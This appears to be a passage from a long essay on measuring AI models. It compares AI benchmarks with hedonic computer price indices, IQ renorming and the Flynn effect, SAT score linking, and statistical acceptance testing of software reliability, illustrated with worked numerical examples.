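Organizations that run AI benchmarks would have to work faster than SPEC. SPEC began work on its 2026 suite in 2020, and its ruling on Intel's compiler came about two years after the first affected version. Companies often withdraw AI models sooner than that, so a ruling that slow could easily come after the model was gone. MLPerf is a better guide, since its rounds come about every six months and competitors check the results before publication.

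## Historical comparison: price indices for computers

A price index measures how the cost of the same goods changes over time. This is easy for bread but hard for computers, because makers replace nearly every model within a few years. Government statisticians follow prices across these changes by relying on the same kind of overlap that SPEC creates when it changes suites. The United States publishes an official index of computer prices for 1978 to 2025, so turnover alone does not rule out lasting measurement.

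### Linking one model to the next

Suppose a market has three products with these invented prices.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product X | 10 | 6 | no longer sold |
| Product Y | not yet sold | 12 | 7 |
| Product Z | not yet sold | not yet sold | 14 |
| Average price | 10 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Chained index | 100 | 60 | 35 |

The average price ends higher than it began, although X and Y both became much cheaper while they were on the market. New and more expensive products kept raising the average.

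A statistician can avoid this by comparing each product only with itself. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index (PPI)* calls this a matched model, and notes that it is straightforward as long as the product stays the same. X's price in year two is 0.6 times its price in year one, and Y's price in year three is 7/12 of its price in year two. Multiplying the two gives

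100 × 0.6 × 7/12 = 35

so prices fell by 65% over the whole period, even though no product was on sale in both the first year and the third.

In year two, X and Y were on sale together and Y cost twice as much, so the chain treats this as evidence that Y was worth twice as much to buyers, without the statistician measuring quality. This works only if the prices of old products react when better ones arrive. If X had stayed at 10 and Y had appeared at 10 with twice the performance, a matched-model index would have shown no change, although buyers could now get twice as much for their money. Berndt and Griliches (1990) raised this problem in *Price Indexes for Microcomputers*, where they worked with 1,265 observations of microcomputer models. An index of continuing models can differ from an index of all models when the market is out of balance.

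Statisticians can also add new products too late, a problem that the IBM economist Ellen Dulberger illustrated with electronic components. Suppose that nobody collects Y's price until year three. No product then has a price in both years two and three, and a statistician who assumes that prices held steady between them leaves the index at 60 instead of 35.

### Pricing the characteristics

Hedonic regression can use a new product's price in the year the product appears. The economist Zvi Griliches made the method well known with a 1961 study of car prices, and Gregory Chow applied it to computers in 1967. It treats a computer as a bundle of characteristics and estimates from many models' prices how much buyers pay for each one. A simple version is

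ln(price) = a + b × ln(speed) + c × ln(memory) + d(year) + error

where ln is the natural logarithm. If b is 1, a computer that is twice as fast costs twice as much, other things being equal. If b is 0.5, it costs about 1.4 times as much. The term d is the year effect, which is the same for every computer sold in a given year and is zero in the first year. Because the equation already accounts for speed and memory, the year effect is the price change for a computer whose speed and memory stay the same.

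For example, suppose X, Y and Z differ only in speed, with speeds of 1, 2 and 4. The equation fits all five prices in the table exactly if b is 1 and the year effects are 0, −0.51 and −1.05. Converting the year effects back from logarithms gives 1, 0.6 and 0.35, so the hedonic index is 100, 60 and 35, the same as the chained one. The two methods agree here because the prices of old products reacted fully to the new ones, but they can give very different results when prices don't fully react.

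Until 1985 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, assumed that computer prices never changed. A company that spent the same amount on a computer ten times as powerful was therefore counted as investing no more than before. In December 1985 BEA introduced a hedonic index based on a study by Rosanne Cole of IBM and colleagues. Because IBM sold many of the machines studied, outside checks were valuable. Robert Gordon's *Computer Processors and Peripherals* provided one. It estimated hedonic equations on two other datasets, one from the magazine *Computerworld*, and built a single index for 1951 to 1984. The results confirmed the official index and extended it back by about fifteen years.

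*Final sales of computers (chain-type price index)*, in the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis's FRED database, gives the official series with 2017 set at 100. The index fell from 41,957 in 1978 to 7,947 in 1989, or about 14% a year. On this measure, computing equipment of a given quality cost about 420 times as much in 1978 as in 2017.

### How far the methods disagree

The choice of method can greatly change the estimated rate of price decline. *Econometric Estimates of Price Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s* (Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport, 1995) found that the simple average price of personal computers fell by about 11% a year in the early 1990s. After adjustment for quality, prices fell by 32% a year for desktop machines and 24% for mobile ones. Over three years, a $1,000 desktop would drop to about $700 at 11% a year and about $310 at 32%.

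They also found that the coefficients for desktops differed from those for mobile machines, so one equation for both would value some characteristics wrongly. Coefficients can also change over time, but a statistician who pools many years of data assumes that an extra unit of memory affects the price in the same way throughout. Holdway's *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index* discusses why rapid obsolescence makes this assumption awkward for computers. One remedy is to fit a new equation to each pair of neighbouring years and chain the results, though each equation then uses fewer prices.

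Omitted characteristics cause a different error. If computers become more reliable and the equation leaves reliability out, the year effects absorb the improvement and the index falls too slowly. If makers cut back on customer support and the equation leaves that out, the index falls too fast. Statisticians can add a term for each company to capture whatever makes its computers worth more than their listed characteristics suggest. This corrects for lasting differences between companies but not for improvements they all make at once.

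The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses regression more sparingly than BEA did. According to Holdway, the bureau's producer price index uses hedonic models only to value changes in a computer's technical characteristics. If a maker replaces a $1,000 computer with a $1,050 one that has more memory, and the regression values the extra memory at $150, the statistician subtracts $150 from the new price, compares the resulting $900 with $1,000, and records a 10% fall.

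Some economists think hedonic indices exaggerate the decline in computer prices. Feenstra and Knittel, in *Reassessing the US Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices*, argue that people buy computers with future software in mind, so they pay for power they can't yet use. The hedonic equation counts that power as an immediate benefit. Others think official figures fall too slowly. Money and Banking's *Are we overestimating inflation again* reports that the economists Byrne, Oliner and Sichel found semiconductor prices were falling much faster than official measures indicated. If the consumer price measure for computer hardware had kept its earlier relationship with the producer price index after 2010, it would have fallen by about 8.5% a year instead of 1.25%.

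These disagreements about the rate are large, but everyone named here found that quality-adjusted computer prices fell. Small errors compound over a long chain. An index that falls two percentage points too slowly every year would be roughly two and a half times too high after 47 years, which is a serious error but still small beside a 420-fold fall.

### The price of a benchmark score

AI models are also sold, and their makers replace them even faster than computer makers do. The simplest way to compare their prices over time is to fix a benchmark score and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, does this with five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. It estimates that the price of a given score falls by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a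 year. A longer report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), compares this fall with those of electricity, batteries and DNA sequencing, none of which ever became cheaper so quickly.

Roodman and Bye's best-known example uses GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a drop they calculate as 725-fold. At the average rate, the price would have fallen about 47-fold over 18 months, so the example is far from typical. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by about 75-fold a year, and by 4.7-fold a year two years later. The average therefore depends on how many newly reached scores it includes.

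Other estimates also vary. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. They also cite earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500 but only 3.23-fold on a 2024 mathematics contest.

All these figures define equal quality as an equal benchmark score, so using them to show that AI ability is getting cheaper is circular. Suppose a model costing $1 per task scored 75% last year. This year a model costing 8 cents also scores 75%, but only because its developer trained it on similar questions, and the cheapest model that is really as good costs 20 cents. The measured price fell about 13-fold, while the price of the ability fell 5-fold. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* expects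 benchmarks to overstate the decline in this way because later models are more likely to be tuned to them and more test questions leak over time. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy and describe their numbers as reasonably representative but not exact.

Their price measure has critics too. One reader of the essay points out that finished work also requires retries and a person to approve it, and expects the cost of all this to fall much more slowly. Another, Nils Lehr, asks how much of the fall in price comes from AI companies selling at a loss.

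### A hedonic index of AI models

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applies the methods statisticians used for computer prices to AI models. It uses 21,024 posted prices for text and code models, mostly recovered from archived web pages, and 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. A method related to IRT combines the scores into one capability number for each model. Ten benchmarks with scores for both older and newer models make the scale comparable over time.

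From January 2025 to July 2026, a matched-model index of the price per token (a word or piece of a word) fell by about 7% a year. A hedonic index, which regresses the logarithm of price on capability with an effect for each month, fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). The matched-model index fell less because it only tracks price changes for existing models, and companies rarely cut those prices. They usually release a better model at a similar price instead. Half of the hedonic index's decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The hedonic index did not fall from January to July 2026.

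Zhu's index can be split into two parts:

change in index = change in average price − (price of capability × change in average capability)

with prices in logarithms. Average list prices rose slightly, by 0.07 a year. The capability term came to 0.58, so the index changed by 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51 a year, which is the 40% fall. All of the measured decline therefore comes from the benchmark scores.

This makes the circularity measurable. Zhu checked whether the ten linking benchmarks worked in the same way for models of equal ability released in different years. Of the nine that this check could reach, six did not, which could mean that questions had leaked, though models from different years also differ in other ways. Zhu then rebuilt the scale without those six. The models' order hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.998), but the price index did. These are the annual falls for three ways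 of handling errors in the capability estimates:

| Treatment of the capability estimates | All ten linking benchmarks | Without the six suspect ones |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random from each model's plausible range | 40% | 29% |
| Pulled towards the typical model of the same month | 53% | 30% |
| Taken as exact | 59% | 32% |

For example, suppose that this year's model costs the same as last year's but is one unit more capable, and that the price buyers pay doubles with each extra unit. The price of a given capability has then halved. If better benchmarks put the gap at half a unit, the price has fallen by only 29%, although the newer model still ranks first. A price index depends on the distances between models, so showing that a benchmark ranks them reliably is not enough to support the index. The decline that remains without the suspect benchmarks is also uncertain, since two of the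 three intervals include zero.

Zhu's estimates of the price decline are much lower than Epoch's, which is 13-fold, or 92%, a year. Epoch tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score, but that alone doesn't explain the difference, because Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above a fixed capability and found that it fell by 37% or 57% a year, depending on the threshold. The studies also cover different periods, and Epoch measures the cost of answering a question, while Zhu's main index uses the list price per token.

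The price per token and the cost of completing a task can differ widely because some models use far more tokens than others to do the same task. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) ran eight reasoning models on 12 tasks. In 32% of pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to run. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, yet running it on all the tasks cost 38% more. Zhu also tried to build a price index per completed task, but the token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026, and the results did not show whether the price rose or fell. The results covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, too few to check the 13-fold estimate.

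### What AI testers can borrow

The official computer index is good evidence against the claim that turnover alone prevents results from accumulating. No product has to stay on the market for long, as long as each generation overlaps with the next. AI companies usually keep an old model on sale for some months after its successor appears, so testers can run both on the same tests. Each comparison between generations adds some error, so a long chain of comparisons would need occasional checks against models whose weights somebody has kept.

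Characteristics are harder to find for AI models than for computers. A megabyte of memory is the same amount whichever company sells it, and speed tests measure time in seconds. AI companies seldom publish comparable facts about their models, and a fact such as the number of parameters would be a poor guide to how useful a model is. Zhu therefore had to estimate quality from the benchmarks, whose reliability is in dispute.

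When two computers are on sale at the same time, price statisticians can also use the gap between their prices as evidence of how much buyers value the difference. Testers comparing the abilities of two AI models have no such outside judgment. AI models have prices too, but these are weaker evidence than computer prices because discounts are private and companies may be selling below cost. Even when AI prices reflect what buyers value, they measure usefulness to those buyers, which isn't the same as mathematical ability or safety.

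BEA's staff chose characteristics and published an index without having to settle what the quality of a computer is, and economists were free to test the index with other data, as Gordon did. The same openness helped Zhu correct a mistake. An earlier version of the paper put the fall at 0.73 a year in logarithms, or about 52%, because it included August 2026, when prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones. The 203 models with prices in both July and August had a median price change of zero, so the apparent drop came from the change of source. Zhu ended the main series in July and reported the longer one separately.

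Such rules may soon matter outside research. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models for software in the consumer price index, without hedonic adjustment. Zhu notes that the economists Makridis and Brynjolfsson have proposed experimental measures that would use benchmark scores to adjust software prices. An agency that did this would have to publish its choice of benchmarks along with the index, because replacing a few of them could change the reported fall in prices by half even if the same model still ranked first.

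## Historical comparison: the Flynn effect and the renorming of intelligence tests

Price statisticians can count dollars, but intelligence testers have no such unit, because an IQ score only compares a person with others of the same age. IQ testing is therefore a difficult case for the objection that a score needs a stable population. The population used to set the scale has changed a great deal since the 1930s, yet doctors and courts still use IQ scores.

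### What an IQ of 100 means

The publisher of an intelligence test sets its scale by testing a norm sample. For the WAIS-5, the newest adult version of the widely used Wechsler tests, the publisher tested 2,020 Americans aged 16 to 90 in 2023 and early 2024 (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, 2024). The sample closely matched the census in age, sex, ethnicity, education and region. The publisher sets the average score in each age group to 100 and the standard deviation to 15. About 2% of people score below 70, which is two standard deviations below average.

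The average eight-year-old answers more questions correctly than the average seven-year-old, but both have an IQ of 100, as *Rising Scores on IQ tests* points out.

### Flynn's old and new tests

In 1984 James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, compiled 73 studies in which the same people had taken more than one IQ test. They tended to score higher on the test with the older norms, because it compared them with an earlier sample, which had done worse. Flynn calculated that white Americans had gained about 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or 0.3 points a year. Someone who performed exactly like the average American of 1978 would have had an IQ of 100 on new norms and about 114 on 1932 norms. Psychologists now call this rise the Flynn effect.

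*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples, totaling almost 4 million people from 31 countries. It estimated a gain of 0.28 IQ points a year on full tests, 0.41 on reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and 0.21 on acquired knowledge. The gains had shrunk in recent decades, and in some countries they had ended. *Pervasiveness of the IQ Rise* (2010) cites evidence that scores had stagnated in Norway and Sweden, and that Danish scores peaked in the early 1990s and then fell.

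The rise in American scores may be slowing too. The WAIS-5's publisher had 186 people take both the new test and its 2008 predecessor, about a month apart. They averaged 101.6 on the old test and 99.7 on the new one, a gap of 1.9 points, which Winter and colleagues convert to a rise of 1.2 points a decade. The usual 3 points a decade would have produced a gap of nearly 5 points. Because scores on the two versions correlate at 0.92, the margin of error on the gap is only about 0.9 points, so chance can't explain the shortfall. But the WAIS-5 calculates its overall score from seven subtests instead of ten, and Winter and colleagues accept that this could account for part of the apparent slowdown.

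### A score of 73

Outdated norms matter most when a decision depends on a threshold. In 2002 the US Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities and left the states to decide who qualifies. According to the Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), Alabama's definition includes "an IQ of 70 or below" and deficits in everyday functioning that began before the age of 18.

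Suppose a defendant scores 73 on a test whose publisher collected the norms 20 years earlier. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities recommends subtracting 0.3 points for each year, so

73 − (20 × 0.3) = 67

which is below 70. At the slower rate of 1.2 points a decade, the correction is only 2.4 points and the score is 70.6, which is above 70. The defendant's answers are the same in both calculations.

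Winter and colleagues describe a similar real case from a state that sets the limit at 75 after adjustment. A prisoner scored 80 on a test whose norms were 16.5 years old. The standard correction lowered his score to 75, so he qualified, but the slower rate would have left him at 78.

Both corrections also assume that norms age at the same rate for everyone. Winter and colleagues cite a study of more than 10,000 American adolescents in which reasoning scores rose by 3.5 points a decade among those with IQs above 130 and fell by 4.9 points among those below 70. If that were true of adults, the correction for a score near 70 would have to go in the opposite direction. However, when 49 adults with low IQs took the two previous versions of the adult test, their scores on the two versions differed by the usual 2.8 points a decade.

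Courts have responded by relying less on the exact score. In 2014 the Supreme Court struck down Florida's rigid cut-off of 70 because it ignored the test's margin of error, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026). A score of 73 should therefore no longer end a case by itself. The court has not decided how to combine several scores. Joseph Smith, the prisoner in *Hamm v. Smith*, had five between 72 and 78, but the court dismissed the case in May 2026 without ruling on the question. Alabama had suggested using the average, the median or the highest score, among other methods, and acknowledged that experts had no consensus.

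A correction for old norms subtracts the same amount from everyone who took the same test, so it never changes their ranking, but it does affect comparisons between different tests. *Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance* found that pupils' scores dropped substantially when schools retested them on a newer version, while pupils who retook the same version gained slightly. A school that didn't know about the norms could easily have blamed its own teaching for the drop.

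### Linking one test to the next

Test-makers can reset the average score every year, so that 500 always means average for that year's candidates, or link each test to the last, so that 500 always means the same performance. The SAT's makers have done both. *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions* (Dorans, 2002) reports that they reset the average to 500 at every sitting from 1926 to 1939. From 1938 there were two sittings a year, and a candidate who sat with the stronger group got a lower score for the same performance. In the early 1940s the makers began linking the tests through shared questions, called anchors.

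Here is an invented example with two tests of 100 questions that share 20 anchors.

| | 2024 group, old test | 2025 group, new test |
|---|---|---|
| Average on the 20 anchors | 12 | 14 |
| Average on all 100 questions | 60 | 60 |

The 2025 group got 2 more anchor questions right in every 20, or 10 in 100, so it would probably have averaged about 70 on the old test. It averaged 60 on the new one, so the new test is about 10 points harder. The tester converts new scores to the old scale by adding 10, so a candidate with 65 on the new test gets 75. If the tester had reset the average instead, the two groups would have looked equally good.

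The link is only as reliable as the anchors. If five of them had leaked, and everyone in the 2025 group answered those five correctly instead of the usual 60%, the leak alone would raise the group's average by 2 correct answers. That would account for its entire advantage over the 2024 group, and each member would receive 10 undeserved points.

A tester can also link tests by having the same people take both, as the WAIS-5's publisher did, but practice on the first test can raise scores on the second. Adults under 70 who retook the WAIS-5 after about a month gained 3.7 points, almost twice the score gap between the old and new tests. The publisher therefore varied which test people took first and averaged the results from the two orders.

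### The SAT after 1941

For more than 50 years, links connected SAT verbal scores to those of the 10,654 students who took the test in April 1941. Those students were a select group, many applying to prestigious colleges in the East, and by 1961 a review had found that candidates no longer resembled them. The links still let researchers compare students across decades and find, for example, that the average verbal score fell from about 475 to 425 between 1963 and 1980.

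By 1990 the SAT verbal average was 422 and the mathematics average 475, although many people still thought both were 500. A perfect verbal paper often corresponded to only 760 or 780, but the rules required a score of 800, so leaving out a single question could lower a student's score by 30 to 40 points.

In 1995 the College Board replaced the SAT's 1941 reference group with 1,052,000 students due to graduate in 1990. Statisticians worked out what share of these students had reached each old score, then assigned the new score that the same share would reach on a bell curve with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 110. For instance, an old verbal score of 570 put a student in the top 10%, which begins at about 640 (500 + 1.28 × 110) on the new curve.

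| Share of the 1990 group at or above the score | Old verbal score | Old mathematics score | New score in either section |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 620 | 690 | 680 |
| 10% | 570 | 650 | 640 |
| 25% | 500 | 560 | 570 |
| 50% | 420 | 470 | 500 |
| 90% | 280 | 310 | 360 |

A university that had required 500 on the verbal section could now require 570. The conversion never reversed the ranking of any two students, and the questions did not become easier, although critics accused the College Board of "dumbing down" the test.

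But the new norm did reverse one widely quoted comparison. Girls in the 1990 group averaged 417 in verbal reasoning and 454 in mathematics on the old scale, which made them look better at mathematics. On the new scale they averaged 495 and 482, which made them look better at verbal reasoning. Dorans says that neither scale is the "truth", and that the question is which one is more useful. A claim that an AI model is better at mathematics than at law depends in the same way on the comparison group.

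Small errors can build up as successive test editions are linked. To check for this, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *The Stability of the Score Scales for the SAT Reasoning Test*, gave a 2005 edition again alongside one from 2010. They found at most a moderate upward drift in critical reading and mathematics over the five years.

### Higher scores without the same meaning

Linking and renorming can maintain a scale without showing why scores rise. If the Flynn effect were simply a rise in intelligence, subtest scores should have risen in proportion to how strongly each subtest depends on intelligence. Suppose one extra point of general ability adds 0.8 points to one subtest and 0.4 to another (invented figures). A 5-point rise in ability should then add 4 points to the first and 2 to the second. If scores on the second rose by 8 points instead, something else contributed 6 of them, and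 people of equal ability from different generations would get different scores on that subtest.

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, ran this kind of check on five data sets, including Dutch results on the adult Wechsler test from 1967 to 1999. They called invariance between the generations "untenable" because they found bias in some, but not all, subtests. So the gains are not simply gains in intelligence, although they may include some. A publisher who set the average to 100 in both years would have kept the average constant while part of what the scores meant changed.

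Winter and colleagues list experience with tests among the proposed causes of the Flynn effect, along with better schooling and nutrition. If test experience is a cause, later generations resemble the language models that improved on older ones partly by practising the multiple-choice format. The bias that Wicherts and colleagues found need not change rankings within a generation, since a uniform bias shifts all its members equally, but it undermines comparisons of level between generations and claims about what the rise means.

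### What AI has instead of a norm sample

A model's rank on an AI leaderboard depends on which other models were tested, just as an early SAT score depended on who else took the test. The Epoch Capabilities Index is more like the SAT after 1941, which used shared anchor questions to link new tests to old ones. The index links them through models that have taken both.

The SAT is also a good answer to the objection that AI models are not a proper population. The College Board's 1941 group was whoever took the test that April, not a random sample, and later candidates were very different. The group could still fix the scale because a link needs common questions or test-takers, not an unchanged population. AI testers could likewise name a set of models, keep their weights and define the scale by their results, even if the selection were odd. That would keep the level of the scale fixed, but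 a score would no longer show how a model compares with its current rivals, just as an SAT score of 500 stopped meaning average.

People can also serve as the norm, since a tester can define a population of people and sample it. AI testers have hardly begun to do this carefully. SimpleBench's human baseline came from nine participants, while the WAIS-5 was normed on 2,020.

Human baselines will also become outdated as people get help from AI. Suppose a model's time horizon is 12 hours, but a skilled person with an AI assistant could finish the same tasks in 4. If the tester times people again with assistants, the model's horizon falls to 4 hours although the model hasn't changed, much as a person's IQ score drops on newer norms. The tester could keep the old unit by forbidding AI help, but it would then describe a way of working that fewer and fewer people use. People who seldom work without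 an assistant may also become slower at doing so, which would lengthen the models' measured horizons.

Dorans had a similar worry about calculators. If students began using calculators that could do algebra, scores might shift because the test was measuring something different. Recording a baseline's date and the tools people used at least lets a later reader tell these cases apart.

### When scores move too fast to link

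The largest difference between IQ tests and AI benchmarks is how fast scores rise. When IQ scores rise 3 points a decade, the share of people who beat the old average grows from 50% to 58% in ten years, so an old test and a new one both suit most of the population. FrontierMath's hardest tier went from nearly unsolved to saturated in 14 months.

Models near the floor or ceiling of a test are poor choices for linking it to another test. On a test of 41 questions, a model that answers 40 correctly has odds of success of 40 to 1, but a model that answers 39 correctly has odds of 19.5 to 1, so one more mistake cuts the estimate by about half. In the middle of the range, answering 21 questions correctly instead of 20 changes the odds by only about 10%.

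Testers can avoid some of this by linking tests through weaker models. Companies sell models of many strengths at once, so a test that is too easy for the best model may still suit a small one, and a new test that is too hard for the small one may suit a model in between. A model with fixed weights does not improve with practice, so it can take both tests in any order. Testers can also retest a preserved model, which they cannot do with the students of 1941.

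This works only if the same questions are hard for weaker and stronger models, which may not be true of small models trained to imitate larger ones. As with open-weight reference models, using several unrelated families would help expose the problem. If the new test appears 10 points harder when linked through one family and 25 points harder through another, no single conversion between the tests is correct. Reusing old questions as anchors is also risky because developers may have trained on them, which is one possible reason for the suspect linking benchmarks in Zhu's price index.

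## Acceptance testing as an alternative to measurement

A hospital that wants AI to draft its discharge summaries needs to know whether one system, working on that hospital's notes, leaves out drug allergies too often. An acceptance test, which is a pass-or-fail check of one system against a written requirement for one use, can answer this without a norm, a population of models, a scale of general ability or a link between this year's test scores and last year's. If every decision about AI were like the hospital's, testers would not need a measurement science.

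### Recht's definition

Ben Recht comes close to this view in *Benchmarking Culture*. He defines evaluation as "measuring the difference between articulated expectations of a system and its actual performance", which he and Raji adapted from Peter Rossi's work on evaluating social programmes. An acceptance test fits this definition well because its expectations are written down as a requirement.

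But Recht doesn't propose acceptance tests, and he distrusts what happens once evaluators make their expectations formal. They make the evaluation quantitative so that it is fair to everyone involved, and they test many cases to cover different contexts. Then they report the average, and everyone optimizes it. He thinks generative AI now needs a different kind of judgment because its research products are also consumer products. Programmers judge coding agents by using them, and he expects customers to judge the rest "with our wallets", which he says no leaderboard will help us do.

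Customers may not be good judges, though. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), people rated a model's intelligence before and after using it for three tasks, and said after each task whether it had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations. Their evaluations reflected their expectations more than the model's performance. A buyer who never writes down their expectations may therefore judge the product by its advertising. Customers also judge late, when the product may already have harmed someone. A hospital might cancel a contract only after a patient has had a dangerous reaction.

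### How engineers run the test

For the hospital, the procedure would go like this:

1. Write the requirement, for example that the system omits or misstates a drug allergy in fewer than 1 in 10,000 summaries.
2. Describe the operational profile, which is the mix of inputs that the system will meet in use and how often each kind occurs.
3. Choose a sample size and draw the test cases at random from that profile.
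4. Fix the pass rule before seeing any results.
5. Repeat the test whenever somebody changes the model, the prompt or the surrounding software.

Even choosing the form of the requirement takes judgment. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give several examples. An emergency shutdown system for a nuclear reactor needs a limit on failures per demand, because it acts only when something else has gone wrong. Flight controls may need a limit per flight instead of per hour, because dangerous failures are most likely at take-off and landing. The limit also need not be close to zero. Littlewood and Strigini note that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk, because surgeons make mistakes fairly often. The hospital could likewise start by counting how often its doctors omit allergies now.

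The operational profile matters because the same system can have very different failure rates in different places. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system makes errors in 0.1% of its summaries of routine notes and 5% of its summaries of complicated ones. In a general hospital where 10% of notes are complicated, it fails 0.59% of the time. In a specialist hospital where 40% are complicated, it fails 2.06% of the time. A test with equal numbers of each kind would give a failure rate of 2.55%, which is too high for both hospitals.

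Benchmarks can also overstate how well a model performs for its users. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. It represents a model's knowledge as points on a line, with the model less certain where the gap between neighbouring points is wider. A benchmark with one question per gap counts narrow and wide gaps equally, but users ask questions all along the line, so more of their questions fall in wide gaps. If one gap has length 1 and another has length 3, the benchmark's average gap is 2. Three quarters of users' questions fall in the wider gap, so the average gap users encounter is 2.5. The hospital can avoid this error by sampling test cases from its archive of past discharges, but testers of general ability have no comparable set of cases to sample from.

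Repeating the test after a change takes a lot of work but is hard to avoid. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit on how much worse this can make the system. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. The hospital will also need fresh notes, since *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) recommends treating test data as leaked once somebody has sent it over a network to a model.

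### How many trials a pass requires

If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester has to count the chance of either no failures or one:

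(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

p ≈ 4.74/n

One failure in 30,000 trials shows only that the failure rate is below about 1.6 in 10,000, and a plan that allows one failure needs about 47,400 trials. The last column below shows how often each plan would reject a system whose failure rate is a tenth of the hospital's limit.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Chance of rejecting a system that fails 1 time in 100,000 |
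|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 26% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 8% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 3% |
| 5 | 105,000 | under 0.1% |

The plan with no failures allowed is the cheapest, but it turns away a very good system about a quarter of the time.

A tester who sees one failure under the 30,000-trial plan can't then extend the test to 47,400 trials. A system that fails exactly 1 time in 10,000 would have a 5% chance of passing at the first stage and a further 2.6% chance at the second, so the risk of accepting it would be 7.6%. Reusing a benchmark after looking at the results creates the same problem on a larger scale.

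The trials must also be independent. Running 300 notes 100 times each gives far less information than running 30,000 different notes once, because a model tends to fail on the same notes each time. If a doctor takes ten minutes to check each summary, checking 30,000 takes 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

### Failure rates too low to test

This kind of testing cannot verify some of aviation's reliability requirements. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a 10-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

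Requiring no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours isn't absurd. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

One shortcut engineers have tried is to fix each fault as it appears, fit a curve to the falling failure rate and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli did this for an experimental program whose failure rate per input had dropped from 98% to 0.08% after six fixes. On the fitted curve, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Each remaining fault causes failures less often than the one before, so it takes longer to find and fixing it lowers the failure rate by less.

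Another shortcut is to have three teams write the same program and use the majority result. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together about 3 times in a trillion. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independent versions would produce. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. The same warning applies to a hospital that uses a second AI model to check the first.

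These results don't set one limit for all software. Littlewood and Strigini's (2011) retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejects the figures of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 that other writers had attributed to them. The reliability a tester can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) similarly concludes that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. If the hospital accepted 1 failure in 1,000, it would need only 3,000 summaries without a failure.

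### The grader is an instrument too

Littlewood and Strigini also noticed that cheap computing lets engineers simulate enormous numbers of trials, which shifts the doubt to whether they can trust the test equipment and whatever decides that an output is correct. For a discharge summary, a doctor or another AI model decides whether the output is correct.

If the hospital uses an AI grader that misses 30% of faulty summaries, then after 30,000 summaries without a reported failure, the bound on the failure rate is about 1.4 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a grader that misses none. If the grader also wrongly rejects 1 good summary in 1,000, it will report about 30 failures even when the system is perfect. Doctors can reread 30 summaries in an afternoon, but to find the faults the grader missed, they would have to read all the others. The hospital can estimate the share of missed faults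 by planting known errors, as long as these resemble the real ones.

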